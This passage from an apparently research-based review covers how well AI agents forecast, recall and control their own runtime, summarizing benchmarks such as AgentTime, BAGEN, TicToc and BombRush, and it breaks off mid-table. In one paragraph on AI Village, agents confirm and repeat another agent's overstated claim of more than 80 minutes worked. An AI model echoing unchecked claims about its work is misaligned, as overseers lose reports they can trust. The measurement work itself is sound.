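| GPT-5 | 6.1 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 (not significant) |

The paper's headline result, that forecasts were 4 to 7 times too long, reflects the averages for the two OpenAI models (4.4 for GPT-4o and 7.0 for GPT-5). The two small open models' forecasts were more often too short.

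GPT-5's median forecast was 7.8 times too long at minimal reasoning effort and 3.8 times too long at high effort. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to longer runtimes, which came closer to the long forecasts, rather than to better self-knowledge. Qwen3-8B's forecasts were too short, and more so when it reasoned before answering, with the median ratio of forecast to actual time falling from 0.78 to 0.59. Garikaparthi concludes that the model doesn't account for its own reasoning, but that may be too strong. Reasoning made its outputs three to five times as long, so the ratio would have fallen to about 0.2 if the forecasts hadn't changed. The forecasts apparently included some of the extra time.

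Telling GPT-5 how wrong it had been on one task seemed to improve its time forecasts. Its average forecast went from 13.2 times too long to 2.3 times too long, but the second figure comes from five different tasks, so the choice of tasks could explain part of the improvement.

A model could be wrong about its speed and still correctly predict which of two tasks would take it longer. On randomly chosen pairs, models were nearly always right, because the durations were far apart and simple rules such as "code takes longer than summaries" worked. Garikaparthi therefore picked 26 pairs on which such rules fail. On these pairs, the four models scored between 46% and 58%, about the same as guessing.

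Eleven of these pairs were counter-intuitive, meaning the task labelled as harder was the faster one. For example, FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise, took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables took 20.3. GPT-5 got only two of the eleven right. A model that guessed would do that badly about 3% of the time, so Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 was judging by apparent difficulty. The evidence is weaker than the 3% suggests, because four models were tested. If all four guessed independently, the chance that at least one would score two or less is about one in eight, and GPT-4o got six right. Five other pairs differed by less than 5% in duration, for instance 5.63 seconds against 5.69. Errors on those pairs are weak evidence, because even a model with an excellent sense of its own speed could get them wrong.

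Garikaparthi also gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six tasks that required tools, such as building a landing page and debugging a project with several files. Garikaparthi describes the forecasts as 5 to 10 times off, which fits five of GPT-5's six forecasts (the sixth was 26 times too long) but none of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's forecasts were 11 and 15 times too long on two quick tasks. On the other four, which ran for just over ten minutes and which it apparently failed, its forecasts were between 0.4 and 2 times the actual duration. With only six tasks and two models that are now old, this experiment shows little more than that large errors also occur when agents use tools.

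### Forecasts of longer agentic work

Newer models do better on longer work. The *AgentTime* benchmark measures how well agents predict, recall and control their own runtime. Its 222 tasks come from 18 existing benchmarks and range from exam questions to automated research. To test prediction, each agent was shown a task and estimated how many minutes it would take. The same agent did the task in a separate session, with no requested duration or time limit.

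| Agent | Forecasts that were too long | Median actual runtime | Typical error | Average forecast ÷ runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 63% | 13 min | 2.6× | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 66% | 10 min | 2.9× | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 83% | 6 min | 3.8× | about 3 |

The typical error counts overestimates and underestimates equally, so a forecast of 15 minutes is a threefold error whether the task takes 5 minutes or 45. Both averages in the table are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few very large errors.

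The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, although Sol typically finished in less than half the time Fable took. If the agents knew their own speed, Sol's forecasts should have been shorter than Fable's. The matching medians suggest that the agents drew on similar ideas of how long such tasks take, regardless of who does them.

The forecasts did distinguish between short and long tasks. *AgentTime* measures this by fitting a line on logarithmic scales:

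> log(forecast) = α + β × log(runtime) + error

If β is 1, forecasts grow in proportion to runtime, and if it is 0, the agent gives much the same forecast for every task. β was 0.89 for Fable and Sol and 1.12 for Astra. At 0.89, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast about eight times as long. Much of Sol's error was therefore an overestimate by a constant factor, which dividing all of its forecasts by three would remove.

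An earlier study in the same project gave a very different result. It used only ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast around an hour and a half for nearly everything, with β values of 0.24 and 0.19. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked well calibrated, but GPT-5.5 averaged 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts were about four times too long. The models were older and made their forecasts at the start of the working session, but the choice of tasks probably matters too. Predicting which of two programs will take longer to rebuild is much harder than predicting that an exam question will be quicker than a research project. Garikaparthi's random and hard pairs show the same difference in difficulty.

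More information about the task didn't reliably improve forecasts either. In a later ProgramBench study, Opus 5 and Sol forecast first from the task description, then with the documentation added, and then after trying out the program. Neither became consistently more accurate, and Sol's forecasts got longer at each step.

Models may overestimate because nearly everything they have read about how long work takes describes people. Another preliminary experiment tested this over 4,100 sessions by varying whose time the models had to forecast. Fable 5 forecast about four times as long for a skilled human professional as for itself, and Sol about three times as long. Changing the verb from "complete" to "finish" changed the forecasts by only about 10%. On one large programming task, Fable forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person, which is more than five months without a break.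 So these models weren't simply quoting human durations, but their forecasts gave them little advantage over people on short tasks and about a tenfold advantage on long ones. This pattern fits a general belief that AI is fast at big jobs, which a model could learn from text without knowing its own decode speed.

### Too many minutes and too few tokens

Agents make the opposite mistake when they forecast how much of a budget they will use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software bugs and a simulated warehouse. The budget was in tokens for the first three and in money, weeks and storage space for the warehouse. The researchers first recorded complete runs without a budget. They then replayed each run up to a given step, stated how much the agent had used so far, and asked the same model for a range that would cover what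 it had yet to use. The model could also declare the task impossible.

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the ranges that missed were more often too low than too high. Knowing the usage so far didn't remove the bias. On software bugs that the agents did fix, the actual remaining usage fell inside the range only 7% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. In a pilot test, agents gave a single forecast of total tokens at the start of a task, and those forecasts were also mostly too low.

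The models were also slow to recognize when they would fail. On runs that ended in failure, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. An agent about to fail therefore tends to expect to finish soon, which makes its expectations a poor basis for timing decisions.

So agents overestimate how long they will take and underestimate how many tokens they will use. Both errors can occur together because a time forecast also depends on the assumed speed. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, which takes 40 seconds. If it had expected to write 1,500 tokens at 10 per second, it would have forecast 150 seconds, almost four times the actual time, even though it underestimated its tokens by a quarter.

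Models may instead recall how long similar tasks take and forecast from that, without considering tokens. This explanation is simpler, but the two studies used different models and mostly different tasks, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. Either way, an agent couldn't safely turn a token forecast into a time forecast, since both the token count and the speed would be unreliable.

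Training improved the token forecasts. After Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the box-pushing puzzles, 47% of its ranges contained the true number of tokens remaining, up from 10.5%. The midpoint of the range was still typically off by 28%. When models were tested on a task they hadn't trained on, only 17% to 36% of the training reward carried over. The models mostly learned how many tokens particular tasks take and gained little general ability to predict their own token use.

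### Reacting to time pressure

To control its timing while it works, an agent has to notice time passing and change its behaviour in response. Wang and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they gave the same six open models 2,017 questions in commonsense, school mathematics and science. In half the runs, they added a sentence such as "I'm in a rush and need a quick answer to move forward!!!"

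The rushed answers were on average 10.6% shorter on the commonsense questions, 8.4% shorter in mathematics and 5.5% shorter on the much harder science questions. Accuracy hardly changed on the first two sets and rose slightly on the third. Wang and colleagues call this shortening temporal empathy, but it saved little time. On the science questions, QwQ-32B went from about 6,850 tokens to 6,330, which at 50 tokens per second would cut the wait for a user in a great hurry from 137 seconds to 127.

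The answers may be shorter only because words like "quick" and "brief" often appear in similar contexts, so a request for a quick answer suggests a short one. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility and say that their experiments can't rule it out. Varying the speed stated in the prompt could test it. A model that understood the connection between tokens and time should shorten its answer less when told it writes 1,000 tokens per second than when told it writes 10, while one that only associates "quick" with "brief" would have no reason to treat the two cases differently.

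Their other test, BombRush, is a game in which the model must find a hidden bomb on an 8×8 grid before it explodes. At each step the model receives the bomb's distance and direction, writes some reasoning and moves one square. The clock is simulated, and each token of reasoning takes a fixed amount off a 300-second countdown. In a harder version, the bomb moves and the model has to use a turn to locate it. The comparison is a treasure hunt with no time limit.

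As the countdown ran, Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B wrote less and less per step. They didn't do this in the treasure hunt, so the decline seems to be a response to the countdown. Qwen2.5-72B changed little because its reasoning was already very short. Averaged over the whole game, however, all four models wrote more per step in the bomb version than in the treasure hunt. Llama averaged 287 tokens per step with the bomb and 238 with the treasure, while QwQ averaged 2,624 and 2,472. Wang and colleagues think the time limit made the task harder, so it required more thought.

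The time pressure in the standard version was also fairly weak. At the published conversion rates, 300 seconds was enough for about 24 to 30 steps of a model's usual reasoning, and an average game took about 10 steps or fewer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B ran out of time in 6% of its games and QwQ in 4%, while the other two models never ran out. In the harder version, 10% to 30% of games ran out of time.

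BombRush keeps time for the model, so it doesn't test whether a model can sense time. The instructions explain that longer reasoning takes more time, and every step shows the seconds remaining and how many seconds the last piece of reasoning took. In the standard version, the distilled DeepSeek model mentioned that writing less would save time in only 28% of its reasoning, and each of the other models did so in less than 8%. In the harder version, the share rose to 44% for the DeepSeek model and 51% for QwQ. Qwen2.5-72B never mentioned it and still found the bomb in 85% of standard games, so a model can do well without stating the connection.

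### Time cues that models ignore

Outside a game with a countdown, models often make poor use of the time cues they have. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents notice that information has gone stale. In each conversation, an agent looks something up with a tool, and the user later asks a question that the earlier result could answer. The agent should check again if the result was a share price from an hour ago, but not if it was the radius of the Earth.

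The dataset, called TicToc, has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, each with a short, medium and long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again, and Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict. They scored 18 models by averaging two success rates, one for cases where people would call the tool again and one for cases where they wouldn't, so an agent that always calls it again, or never does, scores 50%.

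Without timestamps, most models scored close to 50% and the best just over 55%, as expected when nothing in the conversation showed how long the gap had been. Adding a timestamp to every message helped some of the larger models, but none scored above 65%. Most models simply called the tool more often, including where people wouldn't have. Stating the length of the gap outright made little further difference, so subtracting timestamps wasn't the main difficulty.

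The models with visible reasoning rarely considered the time. Cheng and colleagues found timestamps in fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning texts, and words such as "time", "date" or "hour" in at most 16%. Models were also more likely to check again in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models use the number of turns to estimate roughly how old a result is. As in the token-time hypothesis, the amount of text stands in for time, but here it led models to ignore the timestamps. Timestamps are a better source because twelve quick messages can take two minutes and a single exchange can span a week.

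A model can score low even if it judges the elapsed time correctly, because the right decision also depends on how fast a price or a booking can change and how much checking people want. Models may also have general tool habits that outweigh both factors. A short reminder about elapsed time hardly helped, but a prompt with example rules clearly improved the scores of o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models from 2025. Training small open models on people's choices produced large gains. These results suggest that the models mostly lacked the habit of using timestamps, not the ability. Cheng and colleagues didn't test today's frontier models, which may already have that habit.

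### Estimates after the work

A model that has just finished a task could in principle judge its duration from how much it wrote. Garikaparthi found little sign of this when models had no time cues. Right after completing a short task, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds on average for work that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for work that had taken 19. OLMo3-7B came close on average, with 30 seconds for 27, but Garikaparthi reports that its estimates had no correlation with actual durations across tasks. (The paper gives the same correlation, −0.06, for OLMo's forecasts, so it isn't clear that this figure was calculated separately.)

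The errors were larger when the models used tools. GPT-5's estimates for the six tasks ranged from 0.4 to 28 times the actual duration. GPT-4o reported about 30 seconds for tasks that had run for ten minutes.

*AgentTime* shows how much these estimates depend on what the agent can see. It used 23 runs from each agent: 10 in which the agent reproduced the results of a scientific paper, 10 science questions from the GPQA exam, and 3 tasks done in a terminal. After each run, the benchmark asked the agent how many minutes the work had taken, under five conditions:

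| Condition | What the model had to go on |
|---|---|
| Oracle | The finished session, its usual tools, and a tool that reports elapsed time |
| Native | The finished session and its usual tools |
| Context-only | The finished session, with all tools turned off |
| Replay | A transcript rebuilt from the session log, with no tools |
| Scrubbed | The rebuilt transcript without timestamps, other time cues or the model's reasoning |

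Estimates were almost exact with the elapsed-time tool, and accuracy changed little across the next three conditions. Sol's typical error, for example, was a factor of 1.07, or about 40 seconds on a ten-minute run. In the scrubbed condition, Sol's error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's to about 2.6.

The agents' accuracy in the first four conditions therefore depended largely on information in the transcript. Transcripts of ordinary agent work contain many time cues. Test programs print how long they took, file listings include dates, and log files record the time of each entry. Many agents searched their own transcripts for these cues.

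Agents could still estimate fairly well without the cues when a task had left a detailed record. Excluding the GPQA questions, the scrubbed errors were only 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. A transcript of commands, errors and retries is good evidence of how long the work probably took. On a science question, most of the time goes into reasoning, which scrubbing removed along with the timestamps. Some of the extra error must come from losing the timestamps, but some could come from losing the reasoning, which a model might have used to judge the time.

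Astra also declined to guess most often, giving no number in 29 of its 46 first replies in the scrubbed condition, compared with 8 for Fable and none for Sol. When it gave no number, it had to be asked again. Sol had the largest errors. Declining to answer can also be a sign of knowledge, because an agent that recognizes it doesn't know the time has a reason to check a clock.

Counting the visible events in a transcript ranks runs by length about as well as the agents' own estimates do. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, the event count had a correlation with runtime of 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex, compared with 0.86 and 0.48 for the estimates agents gave afterwards. The agents could have been judging mostly by how much had happened, though these figures don't rule out that they knew something more.

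Idle time is harder to judge because it leaves almost no text. The benchmark study also covered logs from AI Village, a project in which frontier agents have worked together on computers since April 2025. The agents reported their working time accurately when timestamps were present, but across 6,070 pauses in which a model chose to stay idle, the typical gap between estimated and actual time more than doubled.

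The AI Village agents also copied each other's time estimates. After one agent stated a duration, the next agent's estimate was typically within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in similar situations where no agent had stated one. In one case, an agent claimed to have worked for more than 80 minutes when it had worked for 74. A second agent confirmed the claim within 25 seconds, and a third soon repeated it. Agreement among agents is therefore weak evidence that their estimates are accurate.

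### Inferring time and sensing it

These results can all be explained without assuming that models have a sense of time. Models could forecast how long a task will take from what they have read about similar tasks, react to a deadline because of a displayed countdown or a word like "hurry", and estimate elapsed time afterwards from timestamps and the amount of work in the transcript.

There is also reason to doubt that current models could sense time directly. Garikaparthi points out that a model receives tokens, not elapsed time. Given the same text, it performs essentially the same calculations whether the hardware takes a millisecond or a second to produce a token, so nothing inside the model records how long they took. Between model calls, it doesn't run at all. After a sleep call, a one-minute wait looks the same to the model as a one-hour wait unless the result the harness returns or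 a clock shows the time.

A model can partly detect how much it has written, since the network has some information about its position in the text. It could combine this with a typical speed learned in training to roughly estimate its writing time. *AgentTime* suggests that agents may also learn how long tools usually take from timestamped tool calls in their training data. Both estimates would be inferences, and they would be wrong when the deployment is unusually fast or slow.

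A direct test would be to hide all time cues, run the same model at two speeds, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's standard and Ultrafast speeds, and ask it how much time had passed. If the model infers time only from text, its estimates should be the same at both speeds. None of these studies ran that comparison, and *AgentTime* leaves open whether agents would estimate better if they knew their own speed.

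## How closely agents hit a requested duration

Duration-following means working on a task for as long as the user requested. Models forecast their own runtimes badly, and without time cues they also misjudge how long they have worked. An agent may still be able to finish on time, because it can check a clock and doesn't need a good forecast. For example, it could stop after ten minutes as requested without knowing whether the task needs five or fifteen.

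An agent can aim for a requested duration in two ways. In open-loop timing, it estimates how much work will fill the time and does that work without checking a clock. In closed-loop timing, it checks a clock as it works and adjusts.

### Aiming without a clock

Suppose an agent has no clock and no wait tool, and wants to answer after 30 seconds. It assumes that it writes 50 tokens per second, so it aims for 1,500 tokens. In fact the service produces 80 tokens per second, and the text comes out 20% short, at 1,200 tokens. The answer then arrives after 1,200 ÷ 80 = 15 seconds, half the intended time. The two errors multiply:

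> actual time ÷ intended time = (tokens written ÷ tokens intended) × (assumed speed ÷ true speed)

Here that is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Neither error is unusual. Frontier models of early 2026 missed token targets by 66% or more on average, so a 20% miss is comparatively small. Speed also varies for the same model at the same setting. Artificial Analysis has measured GPT-6 Astra at max effort at 45 and 54 tokens per second, and its *GPT-6 Astra (Max) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석* gives 71. At these speeds, writing 1,500 tokens takes between 21 and 33 seconds.

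The errors can also cancel out. If the text had been 60% too long instead of 20% too short, the agent would have written 2,400 tokens and finished after exactly 30 seconds. One accurate result is therefore weak evidence of open-loop control.

Tools don't remove the problem, because coding agents spend most of their time generating text. *Your agents are not time aware*, an earlier post from the AgentTime project, reports that thinking and generation took more than 80% of the runtime when Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt programs. The two models had fairly similar decode speeds (62 and 81 tokens per second), yet Opus ran about five times as long. Even an agent that knew its exact speed would need to predict how much it was going to write to estimate its runtime.

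### Aiming with a clock

An agent with a clock doesn't need to know either. In the example above, it could write its 1,200 tokens, check the clock, see that 15 seconds have passed, and fill the remaining time with more work or a sleep call. Each reading lets the agent correct the error that has built up so far. The remaining error comes from the time between the last reading and the end of the answer.

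The agent can't check the time continuously, though, because each check is a tool call and the model needs another step to react to the result. An agent whose steps take 10 seconds gets at most three readings in half a minute and 120 in 20 minutes. Closed-loop errors should therefore stay roughly constant in seconds as the requested duration grows, while open-loop errors should grow with it.

A single sleep call has something of both, because the agent fixes the duration in advance but the computer's clock measures it.

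### How AgentTime tested duration-following

The main evidence comes from *AgentTime*, which ran three agents on each of its 222 tasks at three requested durations, with a fresh session every time. The durations typically rose fourfold at each step, for example from 1.25 to 5 to 20 minutes, so that an agent could have too little time for a task in one run and too much in another. Across all tasks, they ranged from one minute to 60 hours. The researchers removed the time limits of the original benchmarks and added an instruction to the end of each prompt:

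> Please work on this task for a full {N} {unit}.

A second sentence asked the agent to complete the task as well as it could over that period.

A program outside the agent's container started a timer when the agent received the task and stopped it when the session ended. The agents couldn't see this timer, but Claude Code and Codex can both run commands that show the time, and the researchers supplied a clock tool for the exam questions, where agents had no other tools. Agents could therefore use closed-loop timing throughout the experiment.

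Agents could stop before the requested time or run past it. If an agent returned early, the researchers recorded that and didn't ask it to continue. A hidden cutoff ended any run that reached twice the longest duration requested for its task, which happened in 41 of about 2,000 runs.

| Agent | On time (within 5%) | Early | Late | Typical deviation | Within-task slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18× | 0.90 |
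| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77× | 0.58 |
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86× | 0.24 |

The typical deviation is a factor, like the typical error in the forecasting tests. At 2.86×, a ten-minute request would typically end after about 3.5 or 29 minutes. Fable's 4% rate of landing within 5% of the request is close to what luck would produce. If its runtimes followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on the request and with that typical deviation, roughly 3% would land that close.

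Astra's errors were mostly small overruns. Of its 247 misses, 226 were late, and 167 of those late runs were on the shortest duration requested for a task. The median late run on these shortest requests took 1.15 times the requested duration. Sol was late on 91% of the shortest requests but on time for 47% of the middle ones and 64% of the longest.

The wording of the instruction probably encouraged agents to finish late, because "a full" ten minutes is closer in meaning to "at least ten minutes" than to "exactly ten minutes". If any run lasting at least 95% of the requested duration counts as a success, the success rates rise to 97% for Astra, 87% for Sol and 45% for Fable.

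### How strongly runtime responds to the request

An agent can be late every time and still respond to the request, or hit a few requests by accident while ignoring them all. The within-task slope helps to separate these cases, because it measures how much longer an agent works on the same task when asked for more time:

> runtime ratio = (ratio of requested durations)^slope

When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Comparing within a task matters because the longer requests mostly went to harder tasks, which take longer anyway. Pooling all tasks gave Fable a slope of 0.59, more than twice its within-task slope, so most of its apparent response to the request was a response to difficulty.

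Fable responded to the requested duration mainly on open-ended work, where an agent can always optimize or build something more. Its within-task slope was 0.77 across five such benchmarks and 0.16 across the other 13. On one optimization problem, requests for 10, 40 and 150 minutes led to runs of 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes. The slope between the first and last runs is slightly above 1, yet all three runs lasted only 30% to 41% of the requested time. A slope near 1 therefore means only that an agent's runtime grows in proportion to the request, not that it is close to the request.

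### Why Fable misses

Fable ran too long on 79% of requests for the shortest durations, with a median of 1.8 times the requested time. It stopped early on 89% of requests for the longest durations, with a median of 0.3 times the requested time. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, who tend to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. *AgentTime* offers the simpler explanation that Fable mostly takes as long as the task needs.

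Fable overruns on hard questions because it does most of its thinking before it first checks a clock, and then counts the requested time from that reading. In one run, the researchers moved Fable to Codex and asked for 75 seconds on a chemistry question. Fable thought for ten minutes, then checked a clock, saying it wanted to pace itself to the requested 1.25 minutes. It answered after 15 minutes in total. The answer was several minutes late even counted from the first clock reading, but most of the delay came before that reading.

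Fable often stopped far too early when asked for a long duration. The paper's table of individual runs covers nine science questions. In Claude Code, Fable spent between 1.5 and 1.7 minutes on seven of them when asked for 75 seconds, but it stopped within 2.2 minutes on eight of them when asked for 20 minutes. On one easier question, it took 1.5 minutes when asked for 75 seconds, but only 32 seconds when asked for 5 minutes and again when asked for 20.

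Fable can use a clock to fill a short period, and often does on simple questions. It had the same tool for the 20-minute requests but stopped early. Perhaps it interpreted a long request as permission to take longer, or stopped because it had already answered the question. The benchmark measures what agents do when asked, which depends on their willingness as well as their ability, so a low score is weaker evidence about ability than a high one. Astra's results show that it can hit a requested duration, and Fable may also be able to, despite its results.

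### Swapping the harnesses

Fable ran in Claude Code and the other two agents in Codex, so the harness could have caused the difference. The researchers checked this by running Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 18 exam questions and 16 tasks that required tools, with requests of up to 80 minutes:

| Model and harness | On time | Early | Late | Typical deviation | Within-task slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
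| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 61% | 0% | 39% | 1.10× | 0.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code | 27% | 0% | 73% | 1.34× | 0.78 |
| Fable 5.1 in Codex | 1% | 34% | 65% | 2.99× | 0.23 |
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 5% | 50% | 45% | 3.14× | 0.07 |

Astra's slope was about 0.7 higher than Fable's in either harness. Changing the harness moved each model's slope by only about 0.15, so most of the gap comes from the model.

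The harness swap also changed the provider, because both new combinations ran through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers. When the researchers repeated 35 of Fable's original question runs through OpenRouter with the same harness, its slope moved by only 0.06. But its typical deviation fell from 3.78× to 2.95×, about as much as the harness swap changed it on the questions, so they compare the harnesses mainly by slope. Even the small harness effect may be overestimated, because they had picked six of the questions after Fable missed them in Claude Code, and new runs of those questions would probably go better by chance alone.

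Fable ran longer in Codex than in Claude Code in 84 of 98 cases, at a median of 1.7 times the runtime. On the exam questions, it wrote a median of 1.6 times as many tokens in Codex at about the same decode speed, roughly 80 tokens per second, and got slightly fewer answers right.

Astra's slope does not reflect how much less often it was on time in Claude Code, where its on-time rate fell from 61% to 27% and all 72 misses were late. It still followed the requested durations, but a longer delay at the end pushed many runs outside the 5% band. The provider may account for some of the drop. When the researchers repeated 20 of Astra's question runs through OpenRouter while keeping it in Codex, 7 were on time instead of 12. Measuring how precisely an agent can time its work therefore requires testing the whole deployment, including the agent software and the provider.

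### Lateness in seconds

When errors are given as percentages, a small fixed delay looks like poor timing on short requests. The figures below are therefore in seconds, calculated from the table of question runs in *AgentTime*. Each is a median over 18 questions and could be off by up to about three seconds, because the published runtimes are rounded.

| Request | Astra in Codex | Sol in Codex | Astra in Claude Code, through OpenRouter |
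|---|---|---|---|
| 75 seconds | 9 s late (12%) | 17 s late (23%) | 34 s late (45%) |
| 5 minutes | 10 s late (3.5%) | 18 s late (6%) | 50 s late (17%) |
| 20 minutes | 12 s late (1%) | 18 s late (1.5%) | 36 s late (3%) |

Astra's median lateness in Codex barely changes when the requested duration grows 16-fold, as it should with closed-loop timing. Most individual runs were between about 7 and 18 seconds late. The largest misses were 26 seconds on a 75-second request and about 30 seconds on a 20-minute request.

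A constant delay almost completely determines Astra's on-time score on these questions. The 5% band allows less than 4 seconds of lateness on a 75-second request, 15 seconds on a 5-minute request and a minute on a 20-minute request. Astra was on time in none of the 18 shortest runs, 17 of the 18 middle ones and all 18 of the longest. The delay also explains why its slope was 0.96 rather than 1. The requested duration increased 16-fold from the shortest runs to the longest, but Astra's response time increased only 14.4-fold, from 84 seconds to 1,212, which corresponds to a slope of 0.96.

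Sol's median delay was about 18 seconds at every requested duration, so its timing on exam questions was almost as steady as Astra's. The exceptions were a few large misses, such as stopping after 19 seconds when asked for 20 minutes. Sol's overall score was much lower than Astra's, partly because its runtimes varied more on tasks that needed tools.

The delay is probably about one or two model steps long. After the clock shows that the time is up, the model still has to read that result and write its answer. Artificial Analysis measured 2.46 seconds to Astra's first answer token at low effort, and these runs used max effort, so a final step of several seconds is plausible. (A step at max effort can take minutes on a hard prompt, but there is little to think about after a clock reading.)

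Astra's median step in Claude Code took 25 seconds, which allows a rough check. If an agent checks the clock at every step and stops at the first reading past the target, that reading comes half a step late on average, and the answer takes one more step. The agent would then finish one and a half steps late, or about 37 seconds, which is close to the measured 34 to 50. By the same reasoning, Astra's delays in Codex would correspond to steps of 6 to 8 seconds. Real agents don't follow this rule exactly, and some filled the time with sleep calls, so the match could be partly luck.

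Tasks that required tools ended somewhat later. The longest request for each of the 16 tasks was between 15 and 80 minutes, and on these Astra in Codex finished 12 to 48 seconds late, with a median of about 33 seconds. An agent can extend a task to fill extra time much more easily than it can speed up one that needs more time than requested, so it sometimes missed short requests because the work itself took too long. Astra needed 3.1 minutes for one task with a one-minute request and 8.4 minutes for another with a four-minute request.

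### Short requests and other gaps

No agent received a request for less than a minute. If the delay of about 9 seconds also applied to a 10-second request, the run would take about 19 seconds, nearly twice as long as requested. A lower effort setting might shorten the final step, but all the main runs used max effort. The researchers also report that the agents couldn't control the wall-clock time of the answers they wrote. Astra's precision over minutes therefore isn't evidence that it could time an action to the second.

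There is little evidence about very long durations, since only four tasks had requests of more than 8.3 hours. Each agent ran each task only once per duration, so an unusual result on one task could be chance. The large differences between agents are much more reliable because they are based on more than 650 runs each. The three agents come from just two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. All received the same wording, and a request to finish "at exactly 9:15" or "within five minutes" might produce different behaviour.

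### Showing agents how much time is left

Closed-loop timing requires an agent to read the clock and act on the reading. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) tested whether clock readings change what a model does. Two copies of a model played a recruiter and a job candidate, who had to agree on seven issues, such as salary and start date, within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. For each message, the researchers deducted the time spent generating the text plus speaking time at 150 words per minute, and they told the agents about the speaking-time rule. The agents had no clock tool. In the control condition, they learned the time limit once, at the start. In the other main condition, each message they received also included the number of seconds left.

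GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of negotiations without the countdown and 32% with it. The offers were about equally generous in both conditions, but the agents accepted them far more readily with the countdown. The same model reached a deal at least 98% of the time when the limit was between five and nine messages instead of a number of seconds, so it could evidently negotiate under a limit that it could count.

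The countdown helped even without the speaking delay. With a 30-second limit and no delay, agents reached deals in 84% of negotiations with the countdown, compared with 1% in the control condition. At 15 seconds, hardly any negotiations succeeded in either condition, and at 120 seconds or more, all of them did. The countdown mattered most when the agents had just enough time to reach a deal.

Sehgal and colleagues then varied the information that agents received. Reminding agents in every message to act urgently because the deadline was approaching led to more deals than the countdown did, even though the reminder didn't mention a specific time. To benefit from the countdown, this model had to work out that 40 seconds left meant it should accept a decent offer, and the reminder supplied that conclusion. Repeating the original time limit in every message helped less than the countdown. It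 raised the deal rate from 40% to 47% for GPT-4.1 and from 2% to 7% for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, and didn't help GPT-5-mini.

In another variant, the agents had to work out the remaining time themselves. They estimated how many words both sides had exchanged, divided by 2.5 words per second, and subtracted the result from the limit. This is the token-time hypothesis turned into an instruction, with the speed supplied. (It counts only speaking time, so it somewhat underestimates how much time has passed.) The deal rates were:

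| Model | Limit stated once | Time left shown | Agent calculates the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 70.3% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 35.3% | 14.3% |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better when it roughly estimated the remaining time itself than when it was given an exact countdown, perhaps because estimating made it think about the deadline before choosing a move. Estimating didn't help GPT-5-mini. In a repeat without the speaking delay, it did harm, and GPT-5-mini reached deals in 21% to 60% of negotiations, compared with at least 95% in the control condition. Estimating may itself have taken too much time, but Sehgal and colleagues didn't establish the cause.

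The benefit of the countdown also varied across the ten model configurations tested and was statistically significant in only five. Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off reached a deal about 31% of the time with or without the countdown. GPT-5 wrote around 1,800 tokens of reasoning per message, so its average negotiation contained only two or three messages, which left little chance to react. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal in any condition, so its results are uninformative about time.

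These negotiations test whether an agent can beat a deadline, which is easier than finishing at a set moment. The models date from 2025, and Astra's results suggest that newer ones may use a clock much better. The experiments still help explain how an agent with a clock can miss its target, as Fable did. The agent must also adjust what it does next in response to the reading.

### Training a model to use a timer

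*AgentTime* suggests that control over runtime could come from reinforcement learning that emphasizes instructions about duration. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, tried training of roughly this kind on Qwen3-8B. They gave the model a timer tool that reports how many seconds have passed, and began with a million worked solutions in which a larger model had used the timer under various time limits. Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward:

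> over the limit: 0
>
> on time but wrong: f
>
> on time and correct: f + accuracy + λ × sin(π/2 × time used ÷ time limit)

Here f is a fixed reward for finishing on time in the right format, and λ sets how much the model gains by using the available time. A correct answer at half the limit earns 71% of the time bonus and one at 90% earns 99%, while an answer just past the limit earns nothing. The best strategy is therefore to use most of the time but leave a margin.

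Ma and colleagues also multiplied the model's writing time by a factor before reporting it, to imitate faster and slower machines. A model that had only memorized its usual decode speed would do badly here, so the training favours reading the timer over guessing without feedback.

They then tested whether models could finish exam problems in three quarters of the time that an unlimited run had taken. The table gives the share of answers that arrived within the limit:

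| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (science) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
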